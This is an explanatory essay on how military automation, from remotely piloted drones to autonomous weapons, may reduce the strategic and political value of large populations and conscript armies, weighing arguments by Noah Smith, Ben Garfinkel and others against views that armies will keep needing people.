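# How military automation changes the strategic value of population and conscription

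## Mass armies, conscription and military automation explained

A mass army enlists a large share of a country's adult men, usually through conscription, or compulsory military service. From the later nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, the great powers fought their largest wars with mass armies, and a state's population was a fair guide to its potential strength. Military automation transfers soldiers' work to drones, ground robots (unmanned vehicles that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fight) and the AI software that helps guide them. If machines can do enough of that work, a large population may matter less in war, and ordinary people may lose some of the influence they had over rulers who needed them as soldiers.

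### Ways of raising an army

A ruler with money can hire mercenaries, foreigners who fight for pay. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites estimates that foreigners made up half the forces of the Dutch Republic, and more than four-fifths of the men under Swedish command in several key battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Hiring foreigners let both countries, despite their small populations, field armies as large as those of much bigger states.

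The alternative is to recruit volunteers at home. Early modern recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept low pay, and armies punished desertion extremely severely to keep them in the ranks. A modern volunteer force has to compete with civilian employers. A state can afford this for a small army, but the philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick pointed out in 1883 that paying everyone in a huge army the market wage would require taxes high enough to do serious economic damage. Conscription avoids this wage bill by taxing people in kind, through compulsory service.

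Under a selective draft, the state takes only some of those who are eligible. Onorato and colleagues count a system as conscription only if the central government fixes how many must serve and sets a rule for choosing them, most often a lottery. Selective drafts commonly let the rich avoid service. In nineteenth-century France, a man with money could pay a replacement to serve for him until the state ended the practice in 1872. Onorato and colleagues call a system universal if it has no explicit exemption for property owners and nobody can buy a replacement, though it may still excuse students or men of the wrong age. By this definition, Austria adopted universal conscription in 1868, Russia in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. Prussia's official date is 1813, but better-off Prussians went on finding ways to avoid service long afterwards.

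Reserves can extend any of these systems. A reservist is a civilian, usually with past military service, who must report for duty when the state mobilizes. This lets a country keep a modest army in peacetime and expand it into a very large one soon after a war begins.

The military participation rate measures how much of a country's population serves in its military. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) calculates it in the usual way, as military personnel divided by total population, times 100. A country of 40 million with 400,000 people in uniform has a rate of 1%. If it mobilizes another 1.6 million, the rate is 5%. Because the population figure includes children and the old, the share of military-age men in uniform can be much higher. If these men make up a fifth of the population, and only they serve, a rate of 5% means that one in four of them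 is in uniform.

An army can grow without taking a larger share of the population. In the figures that Onorato and colleagues collected for great powers at war, the average army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to about 480,000 in the nineteenth, while the average participation rate stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% because the countries had become more populous. Total size may matter most for battlefield strength, but the participation rate probably matters more for politics, since it determines what proportion of families have someone in the army. The rate can also overstate how much of a country's own population served. Sweden's rate of 19% in 1632, the highest in the data set, is inflated by the foreigners it hired.

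The era of the mass army was fairly short. Revolutionary France declared a general call-up, the *levée en masse*, in 1793, but this was a brief emergency measure. Onorato and colleagues find no general jump after 1789 in the size of the great powers' armies or in their participation rates, the share of the population in the military. After 1859, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger than before, and the participation rate was about two percentage points higher. The wartime rate averaged 3.4% in the twentieth century and peaked above 16%, with the two world wars accounting for most of the rise. After 1970 it fell back to roughly its level before 1859, although this estimate rests on few wars. Britain stopped conscripting in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Onorato and colleagues attribute both the rise and the decline mainly to changes in technology.

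### From population to political leverage

The claim that mass armies gave ordinary people power over their rulers is a chain:

population → recruits → military strength → the ruler's need for cooperation → concessions or restraint

A larger population yields more soldiers, provided the state can find, register and train them. A state with enough money can instead hire foreign soldiers, as the Swedes and the Dutch did.

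How much strength those recruits add depends on their equipment. A labour-intensive force gets its strength mainly from people, and a capital-intensive force gets it mainly from equipment. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose soldiers become 10% more expensive relative to machines, and an army adjusts its mix of the two while keeping the same strength. If it uses 5% more machines per soldier, its elasticity is about 0.5. If it uses 20% more, its elasticity is about 2. At an elasticity of zero, every machine needs a fixed crew, so extra machines add no strength without extra people.

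A ruler with an army of millions needs the cooperation of people who can evade the draft, desert, fight badly or turn their weapons on the government. Harsh discipline prevents some of this. But the historian Dennis Showalter argues, in a 2017 essay for HistoryNet, that mass armies also required individual awareness and commitment. In his account, victory by 1918 depended on small groups that could spot an opportunity and act on it together, which is hard to force soldiers to do through punishment.

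A ruler who needs people's cooperation may then offer them something in return. In this civil-military bargain, people serve and obey, and the state grants them rights, pay or welfare. Onorato and colleagues trace the idea to a text on the Athenian constitution that probably dates from the fifth century BC. Their modern examples include France in the 1790s, where soldiers fought just after the nobility had lost its privileges, and the few countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. They also include China in the 1940s, where land reform had broken the landlords whose former tenants were filling the Communist army. The Chinese soldiers gained equal standing, which people can have with very few rights, so the bargain should not be equated with democracy. Service could also bring social benefits. Showalter describes peacetime service as a rite of passage that entitled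 a young man to marry, hold a permanent job and take his place in the tavern. Service and standing rose together in all these cases, but this does not settle whether one caused the other.

A government that must conscript its citizens' sons may also think harder before using force. To test this, researchers often count militarized disputes (threats, displays or uses of force by one state against another) recorded in Correlates of War, a long-running data collection.

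Automation most directly weakens the link between recruits and military strength. Suppose a state that once needed a million soldiers to hold its border can now hold it with 300,000 and a large fleet of machines. Its population still provides as many potential recruits, but the state needs fewer of them. The remaining 300,000 can still refuse orders, and if they are hard to train and replace, each may have more leverage than a rifleman had. Civilians still pay taxes and, in a democracy, vote. They also don't automatically lose rights when the army shrinks. Americans, for example, kept the vote when the draft ended. Needing fewer soldiers therefore reduces popular leverage only to the extent that this leverage depended on the need for soldiers alone.

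Rulers need soldiers' cooperation at home as well as at the front. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually officers. In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally removes the limits on their own power. Officers who attempt a coup need troops to move against the government, or at least to stay in barracks. A ruler who attempts a self-coup needs troops to enforce illegal orders against a parliament, a court or a crowd, or at least to stay out of the way. Machines that only the ruler could command would make coups harder and self-coups easier. They would be a form of coup-proofing, the measures rulers have long taken to stop their own forces from overthrowing them, such as setting up rival units to watch one another.

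### From remote control to autonomy

How many people a machine replaces depends partly on what it can do without them. The most widely cited scale comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) matches these categories to the more familiar terms of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Adding plain remote control below these three gives four levels.

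| Level | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely operated | Steers the machine and fires from a distance | A basic FPV ("first-person view") drone, which the pilot flies through its camera |
| Partly autonomous, human in the loop | Selects the target or a specific group of targets; the machine completes the attack | An FPV drone that locks on to a target its pilot has marked |
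| Partly autonomous, human on the loop | Supervises, and can halt an attack | The American Altius drone, as its maker markets it |
| Fully autonomous, human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s |

Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, once a person switches it on, it can pick and attack targets by itself. A weapon's classification depends on more than its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, describes it as having an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each attack. The rules may also change, as President Trump ordered the Pentagon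 to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

This scale was designed for questions of law and responsibility, and it is a poor measure of manpower needs. The directive leaves out unarmed platforms, so a self-driving supply vehicle is not on the scale even though it replaces a driver. Automating the end of a drone's attack saves no pilots if each flight still needs one, although it may waste fewer drones. The number of people needed per working machine is a better measure.

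In late 2026, remote control and partial autonomy are in mass use, while full autonomy is rare and contested. Ukrainian and Russian forces routinely fly remotely operated drones, and the ground robots in a Ukrainian assault of December 2024 were also manually controlled from a distance, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Partial autonomy mostly means "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot picks an object on the screen and the drone keeps heading for it even if jamming cuts the connection, as the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains. According to the war-reporting site Trench Art, this spread on a large scale in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for longer-range strike drones. Reports of full autonomy conflict. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and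 attack targets without an operator. A Ukrainian drone developer claims that in a mid-2024 test, ten drones cut their communications, chose Russian soldiers as targets and killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such systems. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder. Outsiders will find it hard to verify either side's account, because a drone that works without a data link may leave no video feed or operator log.

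### The front line and the whole force

A robot that takes over a soldier's post in a trench replaces one person at the front, but it does not necessarily reduce the army by one. People still have to operate it, repair it, and drive it and its batteries forward. Better software changes these jobs but does not eliminate them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, found that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and people to retrain the models for new surroundings. The United States is already turning this work into a profession. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, and a memo of 30 November 2026 gave its planners until 4 December to direct the services on new career fields for robotics, according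 to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Some of the supporting work is done outside the armed forces, in factories and software firms, so the participation rate does not include it. The notes to Our World in Data's *Armed forces personnel as a share of total population* (2025) warn that a count of active-duty personnel understates the share of the labour force working for defence. A state could therefore report a falling participation rate while moving people from the front line to defence factories. Machines can also reduce the number of people needed behind the front. The US National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield* expected unmanned vehicles to take over dull and dangerous supply runs, and described an Army plan for a robotic "mule", about the size of a small car, to carry gear for the infantry.

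Automation can reduce an army's need for recruits by more than it reduces the army's size, because an army also needs new people to replace those who are killed, wounded or discharged. Suppose a force of 1,000 has 500 people at the front, 60% of whom need replacing each year, and 500 in the rear, 10% of whom do. It needs 350 recruits a year. If robots take over 300 of the front-line posts and the army adds 200 operators, repairers and drivers in the rear, the force shrinks by only 10%, to 900, but its yearly need for recruits falls by 46%, to 190, because far fewer people serve at the front. The new posts may also be easier to fill. A drone operator working from a cellar behind the line doesn't need to be able to carry a machine gun across a field, so the army can recruit operators from among people the infantry would turn away.

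## The view that machine armies free rulers from needing the people

If ordinary people gained political power because rulers needed them as soldiers, they could lose it when machines take over the fighting. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, made this argument in 2014 in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* and in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an essay for the online magazine Quartz. Other writers have tied it to a wider theory of why democracy exists, which makes it much harder to dismiss.

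### Cheap guns, cheaper drones

Smith's account begins around 1400, when mounted noblemen who had trained for war all their lives dominated the battlefield. Guns then made it possible for a farmer with two weeks' training to shoot one of them off his horse. After that, Smith argues, winning a war depended less on keeping the loyalty of a small warrior class and more on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Tanks and bombers could slaughter infantry, but they were so expensive that guerrillas with AK-47s could still wear down a rich country, as the Americans found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Smith calls the whole period the age of "People Power".

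Smith grants that People Power did not always mean freedom, since Stalin and Mao used it to build tyrannies. But they still had to win people over to stay in power, and when people lost faith, the regimes eventually softened. A ruler with a robot army would not face that pressure, so this new kind of tyranny could last indefinitely. Smith's turning point comes when autonomous drones cost less than infantry "at any scale".

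Smith then argues that if robots also take most people's jobs, those people will depend on taxes paid by the machines' owners, who will have the means to refuse. Smith compares this to oil states such as Saudi Arabia, where the government gets its income from natural resources instead of its people's work and spends heavily on keeping them from rebelling. At the extreme, rich "Robot Lords" live in guarded compounds while everyone else goes hungry outside. Cheap drones alone wouldn't produce that, because a government that owned the most drones would have good reason to stop billionaires from raising private armies, and Smith doesn't explain why it would fail. But the argument only requires a government that turns its own machines on its citizens, which is easier to imagine.

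In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith says the war in Ukraine has vindicated the forecast. Smith argues that soldiers cost more as a country gets richer, because lifetime earnings rise and so does the value that society places on a life, while machines keep getting cheaper and AI keeps improving. The essay reprints much of the original but leaves out the passages on People Power and the Robot Lords, so Smith claims vindication only for the military half of the argument. Smith now worries mainly that China will out-produce the United States and its allies in drones, and hopes they can adapt without giving up liberal democracy.

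Smith (2026), in *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, relies on prices from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company develops drone autonomy: roughly $400 to $500 for a small attack drone, about $4,000 for an artillery shell and perhaps $5 million for a tank. These prices help explain why drones are displacing artillery and armour, but the argument that rulers no longer need the people requires a comparison with the cost of paying, training and replacing infantry. Smith also concedes that armies cannot yet hold territory without people, even if those people spend months hiding in dugouts.

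### Why elites accepted democracy

The economic version of the argument starts from the work of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites weigh the cost of democracy against the cost of repression. Voters in a democracy may take some of the elites' wealth, but resisting democracy means paying for repression and bearing any damage from unrest. Elites accept democracy when repression looks more expensive.

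In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel uses this theory to explain why democracy spread when it did. He argues that pre-industrial elites held their wealth in land, which peasants could divide among themselves and go on farming. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Incomes also tended to be less polarized in industrial societies, so voters had less reason to demand radical redistribution. Employers even gained from some of what voters wanted, such as tax-funded schools.

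Meanwhile, refusing reform became more dangerous. Crowds could form in cities, close to the centres of power, and unrest could halt long industrial supply chains. Mass armies gave commoners weapons and also leverage, because they could resist conscription until they got concessions.

Full automation would undo most of this. People could no longer hurt owners by striking or rulers by refusing the draft, because machines would do the work and the fighting. If machines could also suppress protests better than people can, revolt would be much less threatening. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Most people might live on welfare payments and a few on investments, with little pretence that the rich had earned the difference. Taxing the rich would disrupt production less, so voters would have fewer reasons to keep those taxes low. And schooling people whose work has no economic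 value would no longer make elites richer.

Garfinkel describes the present, between industrialization and widespread automation, as a period when conditions allow democracy to flourish. On this view, military automation alone would remove only some of those conditions. A state with a robot army and a human workforce still has to worry about strikes, and its rich still gain from an educated population. Garfinkel also admits that the theory leaves many historical cases unexplained and does not account for culture.

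Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk had applied the same theory to automation in 2016, in The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise*, with more attention to the forces that carry out repression. Large police forces and armies are expensive and hard to keep loyal, while machines don't have to be persuaded. Drutman and Mounk accept that elites will always need a few people, if only to monitor the systems, but argue that elites could pay them well enough to make defection unlikely. This is a bold assumption, because the fewer people run the weapons, the more each of them could do by changing sides, and good pay has not stopped officers from staging coups.

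*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2026, notes that empires used to address the loyalty problem by recruiting police from a different ethnic group from the people they policed. Autonomous weapons would give every government enforcers with no ties to the crowd. The essay also argues that modern weapons have until now favoured popular governments because the weapons were so expensive that only a state its people believed in could raise enough money to compete. Mass-produced smart weapons might remove that advantage.

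The historian Harold James, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, sees the issue more as one of legitimacy. Medieval aristocrats could claim power because they did the fighting, and they lost that claim after they retired to life at court. The mass armies that followed the French Revolution gave everyone a similar claim, and both world wars widened the vote because soldiers and their families expected a reward for their sacrifice. James thinks war by machine moves power away from the people again. But one of his examples suggests that a ruler can avoid this bargain without machines. Vladimir Putin has fought in Ukraine with mercenaries, prisoners and men from Russia's periphery because, James says, the people of Moscow and St Petersburg are unsuited to the task. A ruler who can choose whom to recruit may need many soldiers and still owe little to most of the population.

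*Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and why they last, and concludes that the automation of labour and rising inequality threaten them most. It gives automated armies and cheaper repression a contributing role. Automated armies reduce the need for citizen soldiers, and could also erode advantages that have helped democracies win wars, such as more motivated troops and better weapons research.

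Von Knebel separates two military explanations that Smith combines. The first is that rulers fear armed citizens. Von Knebel doubts this because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. The second, which von Knebel finds more convincing, is that rulers need citizens to fight foreign enemies. People asked to risk their lives need a reward they can trust, and the vote is more credible than a promise of money later because voters can use it to make sure they get paid. If nobody has to fight, this reason for the vote disappears, although citizens who pay for a war through their taxes may keep some influence over it.

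The ranking is von Knebel's judgement from reading, and he does not try to measure how much each cause contributes, but it is probably right. Most adults work for decades, while few serve in peacetime, so employers' need for workers gives people leverage far more often than the army's need for recruits does.

### What has to be true

The argument needs several things to be true, and they call for different kinds of evidence:

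1. Elites gave ordinary people rights largely because refusing was costly, and the need for soldiers was a substantial part of that cost. (Historical)
2. Rights tend to disappear once the conditions that produced them have gone. (Historical)
3. Machines will become cheaper and better than people at fighting, holding territory and controlling crowds. (Technical)
4. Rulers will control far more of these machines than their opponents do. (Partly technical, partly political)
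5. Elites will take rights away if they can do so cheaply. (About motives)

Researchers can test the historical claims with data on conscription and suffrage. The technical claims are forecasts, and the war in Ukraine supports them only in part. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that drones have not fundamentally reshaped war or made conventional forces obsolete, and that a real revolution may depend on full autonomy. Smith could accept the last point, since the 2014 argument was about autonomous drones, and Smith described remotely controlled ones as a forerunner.

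The claim about motives has the least support. Smith relies mostly on the observation that people have often enjoyed dominating one another. Drutman and Mounk argue from material interests, but they also describe wealthy Americans who want more redistribution. One of these Americans, the entrepreneur Nick Hanauer, warns the rich that without it they will face a revolution like the one in France. That is a good reason to share only as long as a revolution could succeed. If robots guarded the rich, their generosity would have to depend on the kind of society they wanted to live in, a motive that Drutman and Mounk also find among some wealthy Americans.

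Much also depends on what a ruler wants from the population. In the readers' debate under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader argued that a ruler needs the public's consent less as raw materials and robots replace people in the economy. Another replied that no number of robots could secure a country's mines against a truly hostile people unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. The two views are fairly close, because mass killing ruins a ruler who lives off taxes on people's work but might not ruin one whose machines do the work. The worst outcomes therefore require automated labour as well as automated soldiers.

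People could also lose their political power but still be provided for. Von Knebel suggests that elites might keep providing basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all.

### How much two centuries can prove

Garfinkel also argues from history that democracy may not last, an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of elites. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Other trends, such as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in Europe, lasted a few centuries and then reversed. Witch-hunting took off early in the sixteenth century and had essentially vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel estimates a chance of about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy in a thousand years,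 assuming at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves.

But a short trend is weak evidence in either direction. Christianity and Islam were also once two centuries old, and Garfinkel notes that their spread has still not reversed. One reader of the essay objected that saying young trends "often" reverse means little until someone counts how many do.

The claim that democracy was always rare is also open to dispute. The political scientist David Stasavage argues that it neither began in Athens nor remained peculiarly Western, according to Democracy Digest. He says early democracy tended to flourish where rulers knew little about what people were growing and had few ways to find out. Rulers lost revenue if they underestimated the harvest and met resistance if they overestimated it. These arrangements gave way as societies grew and rulers extracted more from their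 subjects, according to Keane's review of Stasavage's book. Stasavage's account weakens Garfinkel's tally of dictatorships, but it fits the idea behind the valley fairly well, because people had a say while rulers needed something, in this case information, that only the people could supply.

Newer evidence is more encouraging about democracy's survival. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that wealth and competition between parties have protected democracies, and that backsliding has more often preceded survival than breakdown. Treisman (2021) finds that the current rate of backsliding is not historically unusual. But every rich democracy in these records still depended on human workers, so the records are no guide to what happens after full automation. They are more informative about armies, since Britain and the United States gave up conscription decades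 ago and remained democracies. This suggests that democracy can survive without a mass army, at least while the economy still needs people.

### Muskets without votes

The claim that guns won ordinary people political rights fits the dates badly. Small Wars Journal repeated it in July 2026, arguing that the longbow and the musket forced monarchs to trade rights for soldiers. The longbow is an odd example, since it took years to master. A reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* also pointed out that longbowmen, pikemen and gunners were challenging mounted knights from about 1200 and had clearly overtaken them by about 1500. Mass democracy came centuries later. Smith's 2025 essay gives a different history from the first one. In it, Smith writes that gunpowder armies became truly huge only in the 1600s and that the states best at collecting taxes won, which suggests that guns strengthened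 those states at least as much as they strengthened ordinary people.

The other end of the period is also a problem. DeLong (2026), an economic historian who broadly agrees with Smith about drones, suggests that massed infantry lost its dominance as early as 1810, at the Battle of Bussaco. Successful attacks later came to depend on very expensive forces such as battleships, bombers and armoured divisions. If that is right, most people got the vote after massed infantry had lost its dominance.

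The spread of the vote tracks the size of armies better than the type of weapon they used. Mass armies appeared in the later nineteenth century, much closer to the spread of the vote, and von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Riflemen may no longer have decided battles alone, but states needed millions of them. The stronger version of the view, like von Knebel's, is therefore based on mass armies rather than guns.

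Another reader of the LessWrong essay argued the reverse of Smith's theory: untrained peasants are interchangeable, so a ruler has little reason to please any of them. On this account, power goes to a class of trained fighters that is wealthy enough to organize and so large that leaders have to hold a vote to find out what it wants. The heavy infantry of Athens fits this description, and a third reader suggested that the skilled rowers of its warships do too. If armies using drones depend on a large body of skilled pilots and technicians, those workers might gain the influence that conscripts lose, but if the armies rely on a few companies' AI models, that influence would go to a small number of executives and engineers.

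### Drones in the hands of rebels

People who could never afford a tank can afford a $400 drone. Drones may also become very easy to use. Azhnyuk told Smith about one that needs no trained pilot, because the user just marks the enemy's location on a smartphone and the drone flies there, attacks and returns. Smith argued in his original essay that the gun gave power to ordinary people because it was cheap and easy to learn. By the same reasoning, drones should also give them power.

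*Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that much of the writing on cheap drones has focused on users outside the state. Von Knebel cites a 2022 forecast that non-state groups would have wide access to fully autonomous weapons within two decades. Rulers would then still have a reason to appease the public, even if rebels couldn't win, as long as suppressing them was expensive enough.

However, governments would keep large advantages. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI strongly favours major powers over smaller rivals, other things being equal, though it also penalizes large militaries that fail to adapt. One reason to expect this is scale of production. According to Azhnyuk, Ukraine made 4 million small attack drones in 2025 and China could make 4 billion. China also makes nearly all of the world's lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth motors,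 according to Smith. A rebel group has no factories on that scale and must get its parts through customs.

Even if rebels could match a government's drones, this would not necessarily restore the power of the majority. With rifles, every extra gun needed another person willing to carry it, so a popular movement could arm more fighters than an unpopular one. Drones that need a pilot for each flight preserve some of this advantage, but autonomous drones remove it. Ten people with enough money and a warehouse full of autonomous drones might do as much damage as thousands of riflemen, whether or not anyone else agreed with their cause. A ruler would have good reason to fear such a group, but little reason to respond by widening the vote, which would not satisfy a faction that most voters oppose. The ruler would be more likely to increase surveillance of everyone.

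## The view that armies will go on needing people

Many military analysts accept that drones have changed how soldiers fight but deny that armies can manage with far fewer soldiers. They expect machines to take over some jobs and create others in piloting, repair, supply and supervision. They also doubt that machines can hold ground or govern the people who live there. If they are right, a ruler with a large fleet of drones will still have to persuade or compel many people to serve.

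### Judgment near the fighting

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *Blood and robots* (2019) that armies produce security much as factories produce goods, by combining labour and capital. Technology determines the cheapest mix. Tanks can replace some soldiers, but tanks and infantry also make each other more useful, so an army that keeps buying tanks without adding infantry gets less from each tank.

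Armour, artillery and air power have let armies put fewer people in the line of fire. Gartzke argues that armies could not go further because combat involves an enormous number of decisions that machines could not make, so some people had to stay close to the fighting. He calls this need for human thought the "critical binding constraint". He also points out that factory robots mostly took over repetitive, precise tasks, while people kept many unskilled jobs because they were cheaper than robots. Much of an infantryman's work is digging and carrying, so people may keep some of the least skilled jobs in an army for the same reason.

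Remote control loosens the constraint, but someone still has to fly the drone. AI could remove the constraint altogether. In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides from 2018, Gartzke asks what happens when capital starts to replace brain power as well as brawn. His answer is close to Noah Smith's. Military power would come from factories instead of farms and schools, and once machines could make machines, the link between labour and victory would largely disappear. So Gartzke explains why armies have needed people up to now, but he doesn't expect the reason to last.

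The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay are more confident that armies will go on needing people. Their 2022 paper *Prediction and Judgment* argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment it needs. A summary from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, defines judgment as working out how best to act on one's goals and values. Suppose software estimates an 80% chance that a truck is carrying ammunition. Someone still has to decide whether that is certain enough to justify a strike when a family is walking beside it. As software makes more predictions, people have more of these decisions to make.

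This is a good reason to expect judgment to become more valuable, but a weaker reason to expect armies to need many people to exercise it. A commander's single decision to let drones attack any armoured vehicle inside a marked area can cover a thousand attacks. The number of people an army needs to make these judgments depends on how often situations arise that the commander did not foresee, and on how many of them the software can handle. The paper also treats AI mainly as a tool for prediction, a description that is less accurate for systems that can plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

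### How easily machines replace soldiers

A production function, the economist's formula for turning inputs into output, makes the disagreement exact. Let K be the number of machines and L the number of soldiers:

strength = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other, is 1/(1 − r). At r = 1 the two inputs are perfect substitutes, and as r falls, each depends more on the other.

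If an army with K = 10 doubles its soldiers from L = 1 to L = 2, its strength rises from 5.5 to 6, or about 9%, when r = 1. When r = −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), it rises from about 1.82 to 3.33, or about 83%. The table adds two values of r in between and shows the effect of doubling the machines instead.

| Elasticity | Gain from doubling soldiers | Gain from doubling machines | Soldiers needed for the original strength after doubling machines |
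| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes | 9% | 91% | None |
| 2 | 21% | 73% | None |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 5% | 95% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the dividing line at an elasticity of substitution of 1 between soldiers and machines doesn't depend on them. Above 1, an army with enough machines can reach any strength without soldiers, while below 1, the number of soldiers limits its strength. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, an army with one unit of soldiers can never exceed a strength of 2, however many machines it buys.

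Buying the same machines can therefore raise or lower the value of soldiers, depending on the elasticity. Suppose the army goes from 10 machines to 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from doubling its soldiers rises from 83% to 98%, which gives soldiers more bargaining power. At an elasticity of 2, the gain falls from 21% to 8%.

Better software could also raise the elasticity itself, so a low figure today would not guarantee a low one in ten years. A single figure also does not show differences between tasks. Machines may easily replace people for striking targets but hardly at all for searching a village. An army that must do both will move its people into the work that machines do badly, and the number of people it needs will depend on that work.

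### Numbers that come from a factory

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers are worth when every unit can see and shoot at every enemy unit. Suppose one side has A units, each destroying enemy units at a rate a, and the other has B units with a rate b. The first side then loses units at the rate bB and the second at the rate aA. It follows that the sides are evenly matched when

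aA² = bB²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force half as large therefore needs four times the effectiveness per unit to fight on equal terms. If 2,000 soldiers meet 1,000 who are just as good, the larger side can destroy the smaller and still have about 1,730 left.

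Numbers matter less when units can hide. If both sides fire blindly into areas where the enemy might be, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit by chance, so a force half as large needs only twice the effectiveness to match it. Drones that find hidden troops restore the conditions for the square law.

When every unit was a rifleman, a country with half as many people as its enemy had a serious problem, because making up the difference meant quadrupling the quality of its soldiers, which was nearly impossible. With armed machines, it can field as many units as the enemy, and so needs no advantage in quality, if each of its operators can keep two machines in the fight while each enemy operator keeps one. This doesn't work if every drone needs its own pilot, because the number of pilots then limits how many drones can fight at once.

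Factories can also replace losses after the first battle. Lanchester's equations start with two fixed forces and allow no reinforcements. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month by 2023. A state can replace that many drones each month far more easily than that many soldiers, so in a long war, monthly output may matter more than the size of the force at the start.

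*Drones and the Changing Character of War* combines Lanchester's laws with Jevons's paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. The same may be true of operators. If a drone team can do in an hour what used to take an artillery battery a day, commanders may order so many more strikes that they need more people to carry them out.

### Holding ground and governing the people on it

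Machines may be worst at the jobs that follow combat. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* reports military analyst Amos Fox's argument that drones have been strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they cannot take or hold territory, seal borders or protect populations. "Irrelevant" is too strong, since a drone that stops the enemy from crossing a field helps whoever holds the far side and may let fewer soldiers hold more ground. Fox's argument better supports the claim that drones are a poor substitute for soldiers, because they make a garrison more effective but do not remove the need for one.

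Occupying a country usually takes more people than invading it. American planners have often assumed that an occupier facing an insurgency needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. *Ghost in the Machine* compares the 150,000 troops Vladimir Putin sent into Ukraine in 2022 with the force Leonid Brezhnev sent to subdue Czechoslovakia in 1968, which was four times as large for a country about a fifth the size of Ukraine.

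Gartzke agrees that suppressing a population has always taken a lot of labour, and notes that heavy bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control". He thinks the expense helped to end European colonialism, because it became cheaper to leave the job to local dictators. But he expects automation to reverse this, because ground robots could patrol streets and do the other routine work of an occupation for much less than reliable human occupiers cost. A state might even "dial in" its occupation from home. His slides even predict a second colonial era.

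Patrolling is probably the easier part of an occupation. An occupier also has to find out who planted a bomb, which usually requires someone willing to talk. Cameras and AI can replace some informants by tracking everyone's movements, and an occupier who cares little about punishing the wrong people needs less information. The number of people an occupation needs therefore depends partly on how brutal the occupier is willing to be and partly on what it wants. Gartzke notes that knowledge work is hard to extract by force, so a cheap robot garrison would be more useful for controlling a mine than a software industry.

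### The crews behind an unmanned aircraft

Drones can need many people to operate them, even with nobody on board. For *24/7*, the anthropologist M. C. Elish (2018) spent fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 among people who worked on US Air Force drone operations. The Air Force needed four aircraft and 210 people to keep one standard 24-hour Predator or Reaper operation running, with 61 of those people near the area of the flights and 149 in the United States. One crew member flew the aircraft, another worked the cameras and the targeting laser, and intelligence analysts worked at other bases. The number of people in drone work, including maintenance, more than quadrupled in the decade after 2005. In 2015 the Air Force cut its planned number of flights because it didn't have enough trained pilots.

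These figures show that "unmanned" is a misleading word, but to judge whether drones save labour, we would need to compare them with the number of people it takes to keep a crewed aircraft overhead all day. The ratio is also for large aircraft with satellite links, so it is a poor guide to how many people a $400 drone needs. Some of the 210 people were interpreting information, which is the kind of work Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make inexpensive.

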